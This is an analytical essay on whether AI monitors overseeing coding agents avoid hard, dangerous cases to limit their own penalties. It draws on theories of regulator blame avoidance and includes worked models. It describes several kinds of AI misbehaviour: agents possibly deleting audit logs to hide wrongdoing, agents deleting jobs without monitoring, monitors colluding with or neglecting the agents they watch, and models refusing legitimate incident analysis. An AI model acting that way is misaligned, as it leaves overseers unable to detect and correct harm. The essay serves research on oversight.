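# Will AI monitors with narrow mandates avoid investigating the most dangerous problems?

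## What AI monitors do and what it would mean for one to avoid a case

An AI monitor is an AI system that reviews the behaviour of other AI systems and can flag, investigate or escalate what it finds. Most of the systems under review are AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks by running commands, editing files and operating other software. AI companies now rely on agents for much of their programming and research, and since people can read only a small fraction of the records, another model reads them first. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes this practice as common. The monitor may read the agent's actions, its chain of thought (the step-by-step reasoning a model writes out as it works), or both.

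Research on human regulators suggests that inspectors with a limited remit may avoid unclear, high-stakes cases, because they will be blamed for a wrong call but very little for a case that nobody investigated. Whether AI monitors will do the same is hard to study, because from outside, a case that a monitor avoided looks much like one that it never received or could not understand. Study is also harder without settled terms, and NIST (2026), the US standards institute, described common terminology for monitoring deployed AI as still nascent.

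### One case, five stages

In an invented example, a software company tells a coding agent to find out why a nightly backup keeps failing. Two hours in, the agent asks for a permission it has never needed before, to change the settings of the server's audit log so that the server deletes entries older than a day. The audit log is the file that records who did what on the machine. The agent's stated reason is that the log has filled the disk, and the disk is in fact nearly full. But the log is also the only record of what agents did on that server over the past month.

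The first stage is coverage, meaning that some monitor has to receive the record. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic ran one of its monitors on a quarter of the action-taking steps from its most common agent set-ups, but on only 0.2% of other internal traffic that showed signs of tool use. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company has since extended this monitoring to most other internal agent use. If the backup agent runs somewhere that no monitor covers, the case never reaches the later stages.

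The next step is first scoring, in which the monitor reads the request once and rates how suspicious it is. Requests that score above a threshold go on to the next stage. A higher threshold produces more misses (harmful cases that the monitor does not flag), and a lower one produces more false alarms (harmless cases that it flags).

Investigation means gathering further evidence after that first look. To investigate the backup agent, a monitor could read the earlier commands, check what else is taking up disk space, and see whether the entries due for deletion record any of the agent's own actions. OpenAI's (2026) account of how it runs its coding agent Codex describes an AI triage agent of this sort. It reads the original request, the tool activity, the approval decisions and the results, then gives its analysis to security staff, who separate expected behaviour from honest mistakes and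 from activity that needs escalation. Investigation takes computing time and tends to end in a finding that somebody can later check and call wrong.

Escalation passes the case to a person or body with more authority to act. In the last stage, a person revokes the permission, stops the agent, or lets it carry on. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), which draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, concludes that people can intervene usefully only if they understand the system, can see what it did and have real control over it.

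Suppose a monitor receives a dangerous case with probability *c*, then flags it with probability *s*, investigates it with probability *i* and escalates it with probability *e*, and people then respond well with probability *r*. All five steps must succeed for anyone to deal with the problem, so the chance of that is *c × s × i × e × r*, or about 0.59 if each probability is 0.9.

Very little public information exists about these separate chances. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the research centre GovAI, points out that Anthropic has reported how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks (transcripts that researchers write to resemble real misbehaviour) but not how often those transcripts pass the later filters and reach a human. GovAI wants companies to publish the share of output they monitor, the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review, the share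 of those that reviewers escalate, and the delay before detection. These numbers would be useful, but the share reaching human review combines scoring, investigation and escalation, so a low figure would not show whether the monitor had failed to notice the attacks or had noticed them and looked no further.

Monitors also differ in when they review actions. GovAI writes about offline monitoring, which reviews actions after the agent has taken them. Other monitors review actions beforehand and can block them. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes control, which aims to prevent failures, from oversight, which mostly detects and remedies them. The closest real counterpart to the log request is a form of control. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI system in which a separate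 agent approves or denies any action that would take Codex outside its sandbox, the closed-off area where it normally works. In the paper's illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and did not go to the reviewer. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. In the example, a denial would protect the audit log, but finding out why the agent wanted to shorten it would take an investigation.

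### Mandates, hard cases and dangerous cases

A monitor's mandate is the activities and harms that its operator has assigned it to watch. Auto-review has a narrow mandate, which is to decide whether a proposed action that would cross the sandbox boundary should run. Trębacz and colleagues say that a model hiding its intentions could do things inside the sandbox that Auto-review never sees.

A mandate gap is an activity or harm that no overseer is assigned to watch, or that each overseer assumes is another's job. Suppose the software company has one monitor for stolen data and another for wasted computing power. Both could work perfectly and still not open a case when old log entries are deleted, because the deletion is not theft and it saves disk space. Human oversight can have the same gaps. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab’s own code* lists the power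 to pause, restrict or reroute a model among the duties for which AI companies have not publicly named an owner, though someone may hold it internally.

Hard cases are easy to confuse with dangerous ones. A case is hard if the evidence is ambiguous and even a thorough investigation may reach the wrong answer. A case is dangerous if missing the problem would cause severe harm, whether or not the case is hard to judge.

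Suppose an agent reports that a test took "about four minutes" when it took six. A monitor could read the whole transcript and still not know whether the agent was rounding loosely or making a false statement, but the answer matters little. Now suppose an agent copies the customer database, passwords included, to a public website. That is as dangerous as anything on the company's servers, and it is very easy to judge. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann et al., 2026), an earlier report from the AI Security Institute, notes that watching actions alone gives a baseline of oversight where harmful actions are obviously incriminating, as this one is.

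The audit-log request is both hard and dangerous. The facts fit the innocent explanation, but they also fit the guilty one, in which the agent is about to destroy evidence of something serious. Avoidance matters most in cases like this, because a monitor that investigates risks making a serious error, while skipping the case may leave everyone else exposed to the harm. Skipping the four-minute puzzle harms nobody, and opening the database case carries little risk for the monitor because its finding will be right.

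Anthropic's description of its follow-up work suggests that the process is weakest when evidence is ambiguous, even if people run it. In April, the company wrote that its investigations might not reliably catch subtler misbehaviour "where there isn't unambiguous evidence", and that it had not measured how good they were.

### Five explanations for an unaddressed case

Suppose the backup agent was hiding something, the log entries are gone, and nobody stepped in. Any of five things could have happened.

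1. The case lay outside the mandate. No monitor received the request, or the monitor that did had no instruction to care about audit logs.
2. The monitor lacked the ability. It read the request and did not see what was wrong.
3. The monitor refused the material. Its safety rules forbid it to process, say, hacking commands, and the agent's transcript contained some.
4. The monitor avoided the case to protect itself. It had grounds for suspicion and the means to investigate, and left the case alone because opening it would have raised its own expected penalty.
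5. The monitor flagged the case and people did not act.

A real failure has to be discovered before anyone can classify it in this list. Sometimes the damage makes the failure obvious. Otherwise, someone has to read cases that the monitor passed over. Anthropic's researchers did some of this in key settings such as training. They spent tens of hours reading transcripts, and chose a substantial minority of them at random or by other methods that did not rely on a model's scores. They did not find many important misses.

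Logs are usually enough to identify a case outside a monitor's mandate, because they record whether the monitor received it. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's reading of a later company report, describes an unmonitored agent that deleted a large number of computing jobs. Staff found out only from the deletion itself. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but cannot confirm this because there is no monitoring record. A narrow mandate can also take effect after a monitor has flagged a case. In two earlier incidents, Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, inadvertently deleted jobs en masse. The first monitor flagged both incidents, but neither reached a researcher. Anthropic thought this was probably because its second-stage filter concentrates on high-risk pathways. An outsider who didn't know how the filter worked might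 have mistaken this for avoidance.

It should also be possible to tell from the logs whether people failed to act, because the logs will include the alert and its time. On 27 June 2026, a security tool alerted OpenAI to agents probing its research network. Staff investigated, traced the activity to a test of hacking ability, and advised that there was no need to stop the test. In July, agents in such tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

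Refusal normally leaves a trace too, either an error or a stated objection. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the first commercial models the company tried refused to analyse the attacker's logs, because the providers' safety guardrails could not tell an incident responder from an attacker. A model that the company ran on its own machines then did the work. Switching models in this way is a nearly clean test for refusal. If a model without the blocking rule handles the same file, or the first model handles it once someone has removed the attack code, the obstacle was refusal. The file's content should trigger a refusal regardless of the penalty the monitor faces for a wrong finding. If refusals become more common as that penalty rises, the content alone does not explain them.

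The two remaining explanations, inability and avoidance, can produce identical logs, with a low score, no investigation and perhaps a remark that the evidence was insufficient. One way to separate them is to give the monitor the same file again with an order to investigate and no penalty for error. If it still finds nothing, it probably lacked the ability. If it finds the problem straight away, it had the ability, and we need to explain why it didn't investigate the first time. Inability is a realistic explanation and may be becoming more likely. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening, some of them faster than the institute had expected.

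A monitor's written reasoning can also provide evidence of whether it avoided a case. If the monitor mentions the missing log entries in its reasoning but scores the request as routine, it did notice them. Anthropic's staff analysed some of their monitors' reasoning traces and believed that the traces were reasonably faithful and did not omit anything the monitor had noticed. This is some evidence against avoidance at the scoring stage, but the company did not say how many traces it had analysed or how hard the cases were.

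Avoidance can also look like a gap in the mandate. A monitor with a narrow mandate can reasonably leave an ambiguous case alone on the grounds that it belongs to someone else. But the monitor is using its mandate as an excuse if it moves the boundary depending on the consequences of a mistake, for example by treating audit logs as its own responsibility when mistakes have no consequences and as another team's when the consequences are serious.

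Collusion is a different problem, in which the monitor overlooks bad behaviour to protect the agent it is watching, perhaps a copy of the same model. Its leniency would presumably depend on which agent it is watching, not on the penalty the monitor itself faces. Anthropic ran a few small tests for collusion and saw nothing concerning, but conceded that the scenarios were probably not very realistic.

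### The hypothesis

The claim under test is that, among cases of equal expected harm, a monitor investigates less often as its expected penalty for investigating rises.

Expected harm is the chance that the case is a real problem, *p*, times the damage if nobody catches it, *H*. If there is a 1 in 20 chance that the backup agent is hiding something, and the damage would be $2 million, the expected harm is $100,000. The expected penalty for investigating is the chance that the investigation reaches a wrong answer, *q*, times what the monitor loses if it does, *L*. The loss might be a lower score in training or a mark against the monitor that leads its operator to replace it. If the monitor loses 10 points for a wrong answer, the expected penalty is 0.2 points for an easy case with *q* at 0.02 and 4 points for a hard case with *q* at 0.4. The expected penalty is therefore larger for hard cases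 even when the rules treat every case alike.

Self-protective avoidance is a pattern of behavior in which a monitor's choices change when its own penalty changes, even though the harm to others stays the same. The monitor doesn't have to feel fear or want to survive.

A cleaner test for avoidance than comparing hard files with easy ones is to change only *L*, keeping the file and the time it takes to read the same. Comparing hard files with easy ones changes *q*, which affects both the penalty and the usefulness of looking. Investigating a hard case is less likely to settle anything, so a monitor with limited time and no concern for itself might sensibly open fewer of them. Finding that monitors open fewer hard cases is therefore not enough to show avoidance.

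Suppose researchers give a monitor 1,000 copies of the audit-log case under rules that don't penalize a wrong finding, and another 1,000 under rules that penalize one heavily. If it investigates 800 in the first batch and 500 in the second, the result is consistent with the hypothesis. If it investigates 800 and 795, the hypothesis has failed for that monitor and that penalty, provided the monitor understood the rules, which the researchers can check by asking it to state them. The researchers have to count investigations, not escalations, because a monitor can also reduce its risk of a penalty by escalating every doubtful case without reading it.

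A drop of that size on one case would not show that the monitor also avoids the worst problems. To test that, the researchers would have to repeat the comparison with *H* at a thousand dollars, two million and a billion. Most operators could accept a monitor that avoids blame by leaving small harms uninvestigated, as long as it opens the billion-dollar case whatever the penalty.

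## Theories of why overseers leave hard cases alone

Blame avoidance means acting to limit criticism of oneself rather than to limit harm. Political scientists have studied it in ministers and officials since the 1980s. Economists have separately studied how rewards and job descriptions direct an employee's attention. These theories predate AI monitors, but they offer several reasons why a monitor that was able to investigate the backup agent might not do so.

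### Blame avoidance in government

In *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, Weaver (1986) argued that politicians care more about escaping blame for unpopular actions than about claiming credit for popular ones, because voters react more strongly to real or possible losses than to gains. Suppose a minister could close ten small hospitals and spend the savings on shortening waiting times elsewhere. If the people who lose a hospital remember it at the next election and the people who wait less barely notice, the minister is better off keeping the hospitals open, even if closing them would help more patients than it hurt.

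A minister who weighs gains and losses evenly may still act cautiously, because the voters who decide the minister's future give more weight to losses. The theory can therefore apply to an overseer without human emotions, as long as its rewards come from someone who punishes failure more reliably than they reward success.

Brookings' *Policy Leadership and the Blame Trap* (2013) separates two tendencies that Weaver puts under one name. Loss aversion means reacting more strongly to a loss than to a gain of the same size, and negativity bias means paying more attention to bad news than to good. A supervisor with either tendency could make an overseer cautious. If the supervisor hears about one caught attack and one missed attack, loss aversion makes them mind the miss more than they value the catch, while negativity bias may mean they barely notice the catch.

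There is some evidence that people who supervise public servants blame them for poor results more readily than they credit them for good ones. The Mandarin's *Politicians happy to blame public servants — but not so keen on praise* describes research by Don Moynihan and Poul Nielsen, who found that performance data made elected officials more willing to hold managers responsible, but only if the data suggested poor performance. The asymmetry isn't universal, though, since voters have rewarded governments for expanding welfare programmes about as much as they have punished them for cuts.

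Weaver lists strategies that politicians use to avoid blame, including keeping an issue off the agenda, finding a scapegoat, passing the buck and jumping on the bandwagon. Politicians may give up the freedom to decide a matter even when keeping it would let them claim a good deal of credit. An overseer can keep an issue off the agenda by leaving a file closed, and can pass the buck by escalating every doubtful file unread.

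Christopher Hood, a scholar of public administration, described how whole organisations behave like this in *The Blame Game* (2010). In a review of the book, Boerbaitz summarises its three families of strategy. Presentational strategies manage appearances, for example by spinning the story or keeping a low profile. Their purpose is to make the public less aware of mistakes, according to Times Higher Education's review. Agency strategies move formal responsibility or jurisdiction to another unit. Policy and operational strategies limit blame through what an organisation does and how it does it, for example by making staff follow a strict protocol or, more drastically, by giving up an activity that attracts blame.

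Redrawing responsibility and abstaining from an activity matter most for monitors. *Risk regulation under pressure* (Hood and Rothstein, 2001), a study of six areas of risk regulation, found both in Britain. Organisations in three of these areas had come under strong pressure to be more open, which makes a regulator easier to blame. The three areas were the release of child sex offenders from prison, pesticide residues in food and drinking water, and benzene, a carcinogen in car exhaust.

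In the case of benzene, a 1995 law made local councils responsible for assessing air quality against national standards. But responsibility for the roads, where most of the benzene came from, was split between central and local government, so if a town missed its target, each could blame the other. Hood and Rothstein suggest the law may have been an attempt to share or shift blame.

Hood and Rothstein call abstaining "service abandonment". For example, a few councils refused to house ex-offenders whom local agencies had jointly classed as high risk, and central government had to create secure accommodation for some of them inside a prison. Public authorities may also stop giving advice for fear of blame or legal liability. But Hood and Rothstein describe abandonment as a drastic response that is more common among regulated businesses than among regulators. This is some evidence against the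 idea that overseers routinely avoid difficult work.

Pesticides in British drinking water are a closer example of a problem that nobody investigates. In 1980 a European directive limited pesticides in drinking water to 0.1 parts per billion. Industry and regulatory officials told Hood and Rothstein that people at first assumed British water mostly met the limit, so extensive testing seemed unnecessary. Research in the early 1980s then found levels above the limit in many places. Ministers responded by telling water companies that they could exceed it as long as they met separate limits based on health advice. After the government privatised water supply in England and Wales in 1989, new rules made monitoring mandatory and breaches public, and companies spent about £2 billion on compliance. The officials who first assumed the water met the limit may have feared what testing would show, or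 they may just have had no reason to doubt their assumption.

Fear of blame can also make overseers too quick to raise an alarm. Local police and probation officials classed a large number of released offenders as high risk to protect themselves in case someone reoffended. They could hardly leave these cases unexamined, because a 1997 law required the police to keep a register of offenders, and a new offence would have been traced to the people who had assessed the risk. Whether a self-protective overseer flags too much or investigates too little therefore depends partly on whether anyone can trace a disaster to a case it did not investigate.

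Hinterleitner and Sager (2016) distinguish anticipatory blame avoidance, in which people try to keep a potentially blameworthy matter off the agenda, from the public argument about blame that follows an event. Overseers who decline to investigate a case are avoiding blame in the first way, before there is any scandal for researchers to study.

Boerbaitz objects that motives are very hard to prove. A director who hands a decision to an advisory board may want to deflect criticism or get better advice, and the same reform can do both. With AI monitors, researchers can partly avoid this difficulty by changing only the penalty, which they could never have done with the British probation service.

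### When leaving a file closed pays

A simple mathematical model with invented numbers shows when a self-protective monitor would avoid a case. After a first look, the monitor can either investigate the case or leave it alone.

The case is harmful with chance *p*, and a miss causes a loss of *M*. If the monitor leaves a harmful file closed, someone traces the miss to it with chance *d₀*. If the monitor opens the file and wrongly clears the agent, this chance rises to *d₁* because the monitor has left a written finding that others can check. Opening the file takes effort *k*. If the case is harmful, the investigation reaches the right answer with chance *q* (in the earlier formula, *q* was the chance of a wrong answer). If the case is harmless, the monitor raises a false alarm with chance *f*, which causes a loss of *F*.

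The monitor's expected penalty is then:

- *p · d₀ · M* if it leaves the file closed
- *k + p(1 − q) · d₁ · M + (1 − p) · f · F* if it opens the file

Suppose the chance of harm is 0.1, and the loss is 100 for a miss, 1 for a false alarm and 0.1 for opening a file. The chance of tracing a miss is 0.05 if the file stayed closed and 0.9 if it was opened. The chance that an investigation catches a real problem is 0.99 in an easy case and 0.6 in a hard one, and the chance of a false alarm on a harmless case is 0.2.

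The same formulas give society's losses if both tracing chances are set to 1, because a missed attack does its damage whether or not anyone traces it to the monitor.

| | File left closed | File opened |
|---|---|---|
| Easy case, cost to the monitor | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Hard case, cost to the monitor | 0.50 | 3.88 |
| Easy case, cost to society | 10.00 | 0.38 |
| Hard case, cost to society | 10.00 | 4.28 |

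The monitor opens the easy file and leaves the hard one. Opening the hard file would give the monitor an expected penalty of 3.88. Of this, 3.6 comes from the risk of clearing a harmful case: a 0.1 chance that the case is harmful, times a 0.4 chance that the monitor wrongly clears it, times a 0.9 chance that someone traces the mistake, times a penalty of 100. Effort and false alarms add only 0.28. Opening the hard file would cut society's expected loss by more than half, but it would make the monitor's own expected penalty almost eight times as large.

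For a monitor that cared only about society, opening the hard file would also be worth less than opening the easy one, because it saves 5.72 rather than 9.62. If time were short, the monitor would be right to open the easy file first, but it would still open the hard one if it had time. With these numbers, society gains from an investigation that has even a 3% chance of catching a real problem, while the self-protective monitor opens a file only if that chance is at least 97.6%.

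In this model, the monitor also has a stronger incentive to avoid hard cases as they become more dangerous. Rearranging the two formulas shows that the monitor opens a file only if

*p · M · (d₀ − (1 − q) · d₁) > k + (1 − p) · f · F*

If the bracket is negative, raising *M* makes the left side more negative, so the monitor will leave the file closed however dangerous the problem is. With these tracing chances, the bracket is negative whenever an investigation has more than about a 5.6% chance of missing a real problem. Suppose a miss in the hard case did 1,000 units of harm instead of 100. The monitor would face a penalty of 5 if it left the file closed and 36.28 if it opened it, while society would lose 100 if the file stayed closed and 40.28 if the monitor opened it. An operator who reacted to a scandal by multiplying the penalty for every traced miss would therefore give the monitor even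 more reason to leave hard files alone.

The pattern reverses in easy cases. With the same numbers, the monitor opens an easy file only if the loss from a miss would exceed about 68. An operator who judged the monitor by how it handled clear and serious cases would therefore see nothing wrong with it.

The weakest assumption is that the chance of tracing a miss to a closed file stays at 0.05 however bad the harm is. After a major disaster, investigators may search the logs and ask why nobody opened the file. If that chance rose to 0.4 for a harm of 1,000, the monitor would lose 40 by leaving the hard file closed and 36.28 by opening it, so it would do better to open it. The monitor therefore avoids the most dangerous cases only if severe harms are hard to trace. That seems most likely if the damage appears slowly or the harmful act destroys its own evidence, as deleting the audit log would.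 Random audits of closed files would also raise the chance of tracing a miss, and a high enough audit rate would lead the monitor to open the hard file.

The same formulas explain why the British officials overused the high-risk label. If the tracing chance is 0.9 for closed files too, the overseer's expected loss is 9 for leaving the hard file closed and still 3.88 for opening it. An overseer with the same dislike of blame now investigates, and if false alarms do it little harm, it will tend to flag anything doubtful.

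In this model, the monitor's supervisors learn of more failures from opened files than from unopened ones, because opened files contain a finding. This can happen even if nobody is biased against bad news and the supervisors treat every failure they learn of fairly.

Greater openness could make things worse. In *What happens when transparency meets blame-avoidance?*, Hood (2007) examined how transparency can backfire when organisations are trying to avoid blame. Suppose a company publishes every finding its monitor makes but nothing about the files it left unopened. Outsiders can check the findings more easily, which raises *d₁* but leaves *d₀* unchanged. Publishing a random sample of the unopened files as well would narrow the gap between the two chances.

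The model omits the option of escalating a file without reading it. If escalating has little downside for the monitor, a self-protective monitor will often prefer it to the other two options. The person who receives the file then has to decide whether to open it, and may face a similar pair of penalties.

### What could play the part of blame for an AI

An obvious objection is that a monitor has no career, salary or pension to lose. In many set-ups it also starts each file with no memory of the last one, so it has no remembered reputation to protect. Such a monitor seems to have little to look ahead to, unlike Weaver's politicians, who have an election to consider.

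The reply is that the theory only requires a penalty to have shaped the monitor's behaviour, possibly entirely in the past. In reinforcement learning, a common method of training language models, a system scores the model's attempts at a task and adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. If opening an ambiguous file led to a lower average score during training than leaving it closed, the trained monitor would tend to leave such files closed. It could keep doing so after deployment, when nobody was scoring it, even if it had no internal representation of a penalty.

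Whether training contains such a penalty depends on how developers score the monitor. If they train it on synthetic attacks, they know which transcripts are harmful because they wrote them, so they can penalize every miss in full, whether or not the monitor opened the file. Both tracing chances are then 1, and the monitor's costs are the same as society's in the table, 10 for leaving the hard file closed and 4.28 for opening it. Such training would teach a monitor to investigate hard cases, which is a serious argument against expecting avoidance wherever developers train monitors mainly on labelled examples.

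The argument is weaker if the score comes from someone reading the monitor's reports. A monitor that doesn't investigate a case writes no report, or perhaps one line, so a grader has little to criticise. If it does investigate, it writes several pages of claims about what the agent did and why, any of which could be wrong. Real ambiguous cases are the hardest to label, so they are the most likely to depend on a grader's opinion. If the grader marks down confident findings that turn out to be wrong but accepts "insufficient evidence" without checking whether the monitor looked for any, training will reward the monitor for not looking.

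A developer could also get a monitor that avoids hard cases just by choosing which monitors to keep, without training any of them. Suppose a company tries out a dozen combinations of model and instructions. Its staff deal with false alarms every day but rarely hear about a problem the monitor missed. They drop the combination that raises the most false alarms, then the next, and after a few rounds they have a monitor that rarely raises an alarm. In the worked example, if the staff act as though the penalty for a false alarm were 30 instead of 1, opening even the easy file carries a penalty of 5.59, compared with 0.50 for leaving it closed.

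But this kind of selection acts on flags, because those are what staff notice. A monitor that investigates a great deal but flags little could stay in use, so a low flag rate doesn't prove that a monitor has stopped investigating. Researchers would have to check how much evidence it gathered. Selection can also favour noisy monitors. After a public failure, a company may replace the monitor that missed it with one that flags almost everything.

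AI monitors may also learn to avoid hard cases by imitating people. Language models first learn to predict enormous amounts of human writing, including audit reports, legal letters and committee minutes, some of it written by people who feared blame. A model given an auditor's job may pick up an auditor's caution along with the vocabulary, and decide that a matter is "outside the scope of this review" because auditors often do. But human writing also includes many detectives, investigative journalists and whistleblowers who pursue matters that others would rather leave alone, and there is no theoretical reason to expect the cautious examples to have more influence.

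These possible sources call for different experiments. The test with two batches of 1,000 copies changed only the penalty stated in the monitor's instructions. It would detect a monitor that works out what is good for its score and acts on it, and experiments on reward-seeking have examined whether models do this. But it could miss a habit learned in training. A monitor that had learned to leave ambiguous files closed might investigate 500 of the 1,000 copies in each batch, whatever penalty its instructions stated, and the researchers would wrongly conclude that self-protection had played no part. To detect such a habit, they would have to train two copies of a monitor under different penalties, then give both the same files and instructions.

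### The case for narrow mandates

An overseer may also neglect hard cases because other work is better rewarded. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), studied an employee with several tasks whose employer can measure the results of only some of them. In a simple version of their model, the employee finds an hour of work equally burdensome whichever task it goes to, and so spends each hour on the task that earns the most. A bonus for the measured task therefore draws effort away from the unmeasured one. One of their examples is paying teachers according to pupils' test scores, which could lead teachers to neglect curiosity and creative thinking. If the neglected task matters enough, the employer does better to pay a flat salary.

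Suppose a monitor can read 1,000 pages a day, and its operator scores it by the number of files it settles. An easy file takes 10 pages and a hard one takes 200, but each counts for one point. The monitor could settle 20 easy files in the pages it takes to settle one hard one, so it gives up 20 points to gain one. It will leave the hard files alone even if there is no penalty for a wrong finding.

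Crowding out and self-protection can therefore look the same in the logs but need different remedies. Removing the penalty for mistakes would not change this monitor's behavior, because it never faced one. The operator would have to stop scoring it by file count, or give a hard file enough points to justify the time spent reading it.

Holmström and Milgrom propose solving this by dividing up the work. An employer can put the tasks that are easy to measure in one job, with strong rewards, and the tasks that are hard to measure in another, with weak ones. The person in the second job then has no better-rewarded task to turn to instead. In monitoring, one system would score transcripts quickly and be judged on its numbers, while a separate system would investigate with no daily target. OpenAI's arrangement for Codex is roughly similar, since Auto-review and the triage agent are separate systems.

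Mathias Dewatripont, Ian Jewitt and Jean Tirole made another argument for focus in the second part of *The Economics of Career Concerns* (1999). They considered government officials, who seldom earn bonuses and work partly for their reputations. Outsiders judge an official's ability by the agency's results. If the agency has many goals, or nobody is sure which ones it is pursuing, its results reveal less about that ability. Extra effort then does less for the official's reputation, so the official works less hard. A clear, narrow mission strengthens the link between effort and reputation. Clare Leaver later examined how concern for reputation affects American utility regulators.

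An operator choosing between AI monitors has a similar problem judging ability from results. Suppose it can run 100 synthetic attacks as tests. If the monitor watches for only one type of harm, all 100 can test for that type, and the operator will easily distinguish a monitor that catches 90% of attacks from one that catches 60%. If the monitor watches for 20 types, each gets five tests, and a monitor that catches only 60% of attacks of one type would still catch at least four of the five about a third of the time. Giving a monitor too many types of harm to watch for can therefore keep the operator from noticing that it performs poorly.

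A narrow mandate could also reduce blame avoidance within its boundaries. If only one monitor is responsible for audit logs and somebody later discovers that an agent destroyed them, it is clear which monitor should have opened the file. In the worked example, this raises *d₀*, the chance of tracing a miss to a closed file, which gives the monitor a reason to investigate. The theories therefore give reasons to expect a monitor with a narrow mandate to do better work on the cases that clearly belong to it.

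### Problems that belong to several overseers

Narrow mandates cause difficulty at their edges. *Recognizing the Regulatory Commons* (2003), by the legal scholar William Buzbee, explains why regulators may neglect a problem that several of them could act on. The term "regulatory commons" recalls the tragedy of the commons, in which herders who share a pasture overgraze it. A regulatory commons results in too little regulation.

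Each potential regulator has several reasons to hold back. The public is unlikely to blame any one of them for a bad situation that has existed for years. A regulator that acts can't control the others, whose actions may make its rules ineffective, and it would get little credit for trying. Buzbee adds, drawing partly on behavioural economics, that changing the status quo is especially unattractive when the harm is spread widely and authority over it is fragmented.

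In the worked example, splitting the blame between just two monitors is enough to keep the easy file closed. Suppose either monitor could open it. If neither does and the case turns out to be harmful, they share the blame equally, but a monitor that opens the file and gets it wrong takes all the blame. Each monitor's expected penalty for leaving the file closed falls from 0.50 to 0.25, while the penalty for opening it is still 0.37. Both therefore leave it closed, even though an investigation would settle the case 99% of the time and reduce society's expected loss from 10 to 0.38. If no monitor is responsible for the file, the penalty for leaving it closed is zero, so no self-protective monitor will open it, however easy or dangerous the case.

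A gap in a monitor's mandate can leave easy cases unaddressed as well as hard ones, so it is a broader problem than a single overseer avoiding blame. The monitor is also less at fault than an overseer who avoids blame, because the operator created the gap and a better-motivated monitor with the same instructions might leave the same cases alone.

Telling overseers to work together may not be enough. *Blame Avoidance and Network Coordination*, a study of crisis response, argues that agencies often belong to a joint effort out of political responsibility rather than by choice. They may care at least as much about their reputation outside the group as within it, so each one protects itself, and trust and coordination suffer. Hood and Rothstein describe more mixed results among the British agencies that managed released sex offenders. Working together improved the flow of information between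 them, which helped them manage the risk, but it also spread responsibility so that no single agency would take the blame for a tragedy.

AI monitors may be easier to coordinate than agencies, since one company can run all of them and give them a shared score. But a shared score brings back the problem of divided blame. If ten monitors all lose a point whenever one misses something, no monitor has much more reason than the other nine to investigate a case.

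A rival tradition holds that regulators do too much. Buzbee reviews several theories of overregulation, many of them from public choice, the branch of economics that treats officials and politicians as pursuing their own interests. An agency may want more staff, a larger budget or more authority, and a wider mandate helps it get them. An AI monitor has no obvious use for a larger budget, but if its score rose with every flag, it would have a reason to stretch its mandate as far as the wording allowed. Its operator would then see overreach rather than avoidance.

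### What each theory predicts

All of these theories can explain a log entry showing that the monitor received a hard file and never opened it. They differ on which change should lead the monitor to open the next hard file.

| Why the hard file stays closed | Change that should get it opened |
|---|---|
| The monitor is responding to a stated penalty | Lower the stated penalty for a wrong finding |
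| Training under a penalty left a habit | Retrain the monitor with a lower penalty |
| Work that pays better crowds it out | Stop rewarding volume, or reward the investigation itself |
| Several monitors share the case, or none owns it | Make one monitor responsible for it |

More than one of these theories could be true of the same monitor, so removing one cause might have little effect. If a company stopped penalizing its monitor for mistakes but still measured it by the number of files it reviewed per day, the company could see no improvement and wrongly conclude that the penalty had never contributed to the problem.

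Theory alone can't establish that any actual monitor behaves in these ways. In the worked example, the monitor avoids hard cases if the chance of tracing a miss to a closed file is 0.05, and investigates them if the chance is 0.9. Weaver, Hood and the economists don't show where a particular company's monitor falls between the two, or whether its training made it sensitive to penalties in the first place. A company could at least measure the tracing chance. It could plant harmful transcripts among its agents' records, wait for the monitor to leave some of them closed, and count how many of those misses its staff trace back to the monitor without being told where to look.

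## Statistical and field studies of regulators, inspectors and police

Economists have measured how human overseers respond when the personal consequences of a mistake become more or less severe. In the most useful studies, the rules changed for some overseers but not for similar ones elsewhere, so researchers could compare the two groups. Few of these studies recorded how dangerous the neglected cases were.

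### Fear of criticism

In most American states, a public utility commission decides how much revenue a private electricity company may collect from its customers. If the company's costs fall, customers overpay until somebody opens a rate review, a court-like hearing to recalculate those costs. The company won't ask for a review that would lower its income, so the commission has to start one.

Leaver (2007), in *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior*, asked whether commissioners avoid opening such reviews for fear of criticism. The economist George Hilton coined "minimal squawk" in 1972 to describe regulators who kept companies quiet in the hope of a job in the industry. Laws have since largely closed off those jobs, so Leaver looked instead at commissioners' reputations among their peers and other future employers.

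In Leaver's model, commissioners want to do a good job and to look competent. Some read evidence better than others, and each knows their own ability, but outsiders don't. If a commissioner opens a review when costs have not fallen, the company publicises the mistake, but if the commissioner fails to open one when costs have fallen, the company keeps quiet because it benefits.

Suppose half of all commissioners are able and read the evidence correctly 90% of the time, while the other half are weaker and read it correctly 60% of the time. Outsiders initially give each commissioner a 50% chance of being able. If everyone acts on the evidence, a justified review raises that estimate to 60%, a mistaken one lowers it to 20%, and doing nothing leaves it at 50%. An able commissioner who sees evidence of falling costs and opens a review can expect to end up at 56%, but a weaker one can expect only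 44%. A weaker commissioner's reputation is therefore safer if they don't open the review.

If weaker commissioners never opened a review, outsiders would treat any review as proof of ability, and a weak commissioner would gain by opening one. Leaver shows that weaker commissioners therefore sometimes act on the evidence and sometimes do nothing, and that they do nothing more often the more they care about reputation. The bias disappears if outsiders learn about both kinds of mistake or about neither, so criticism makes these regulators timid only when it is one-sided, as blame was in the worked model.

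Leaver could not observe fear of criticism directly, so she used the length of commissioners' terms instead. Commissioners with long terms won't need another job as soon and should worry less about their reputation, so longer terms should lead to more reviews when costs are falling. The theory of regulatory capture, in which companies win regulators over with bribes or favours, predicts that longer terms lead to fewer reviews, because corrupt relationships have more time to develop.

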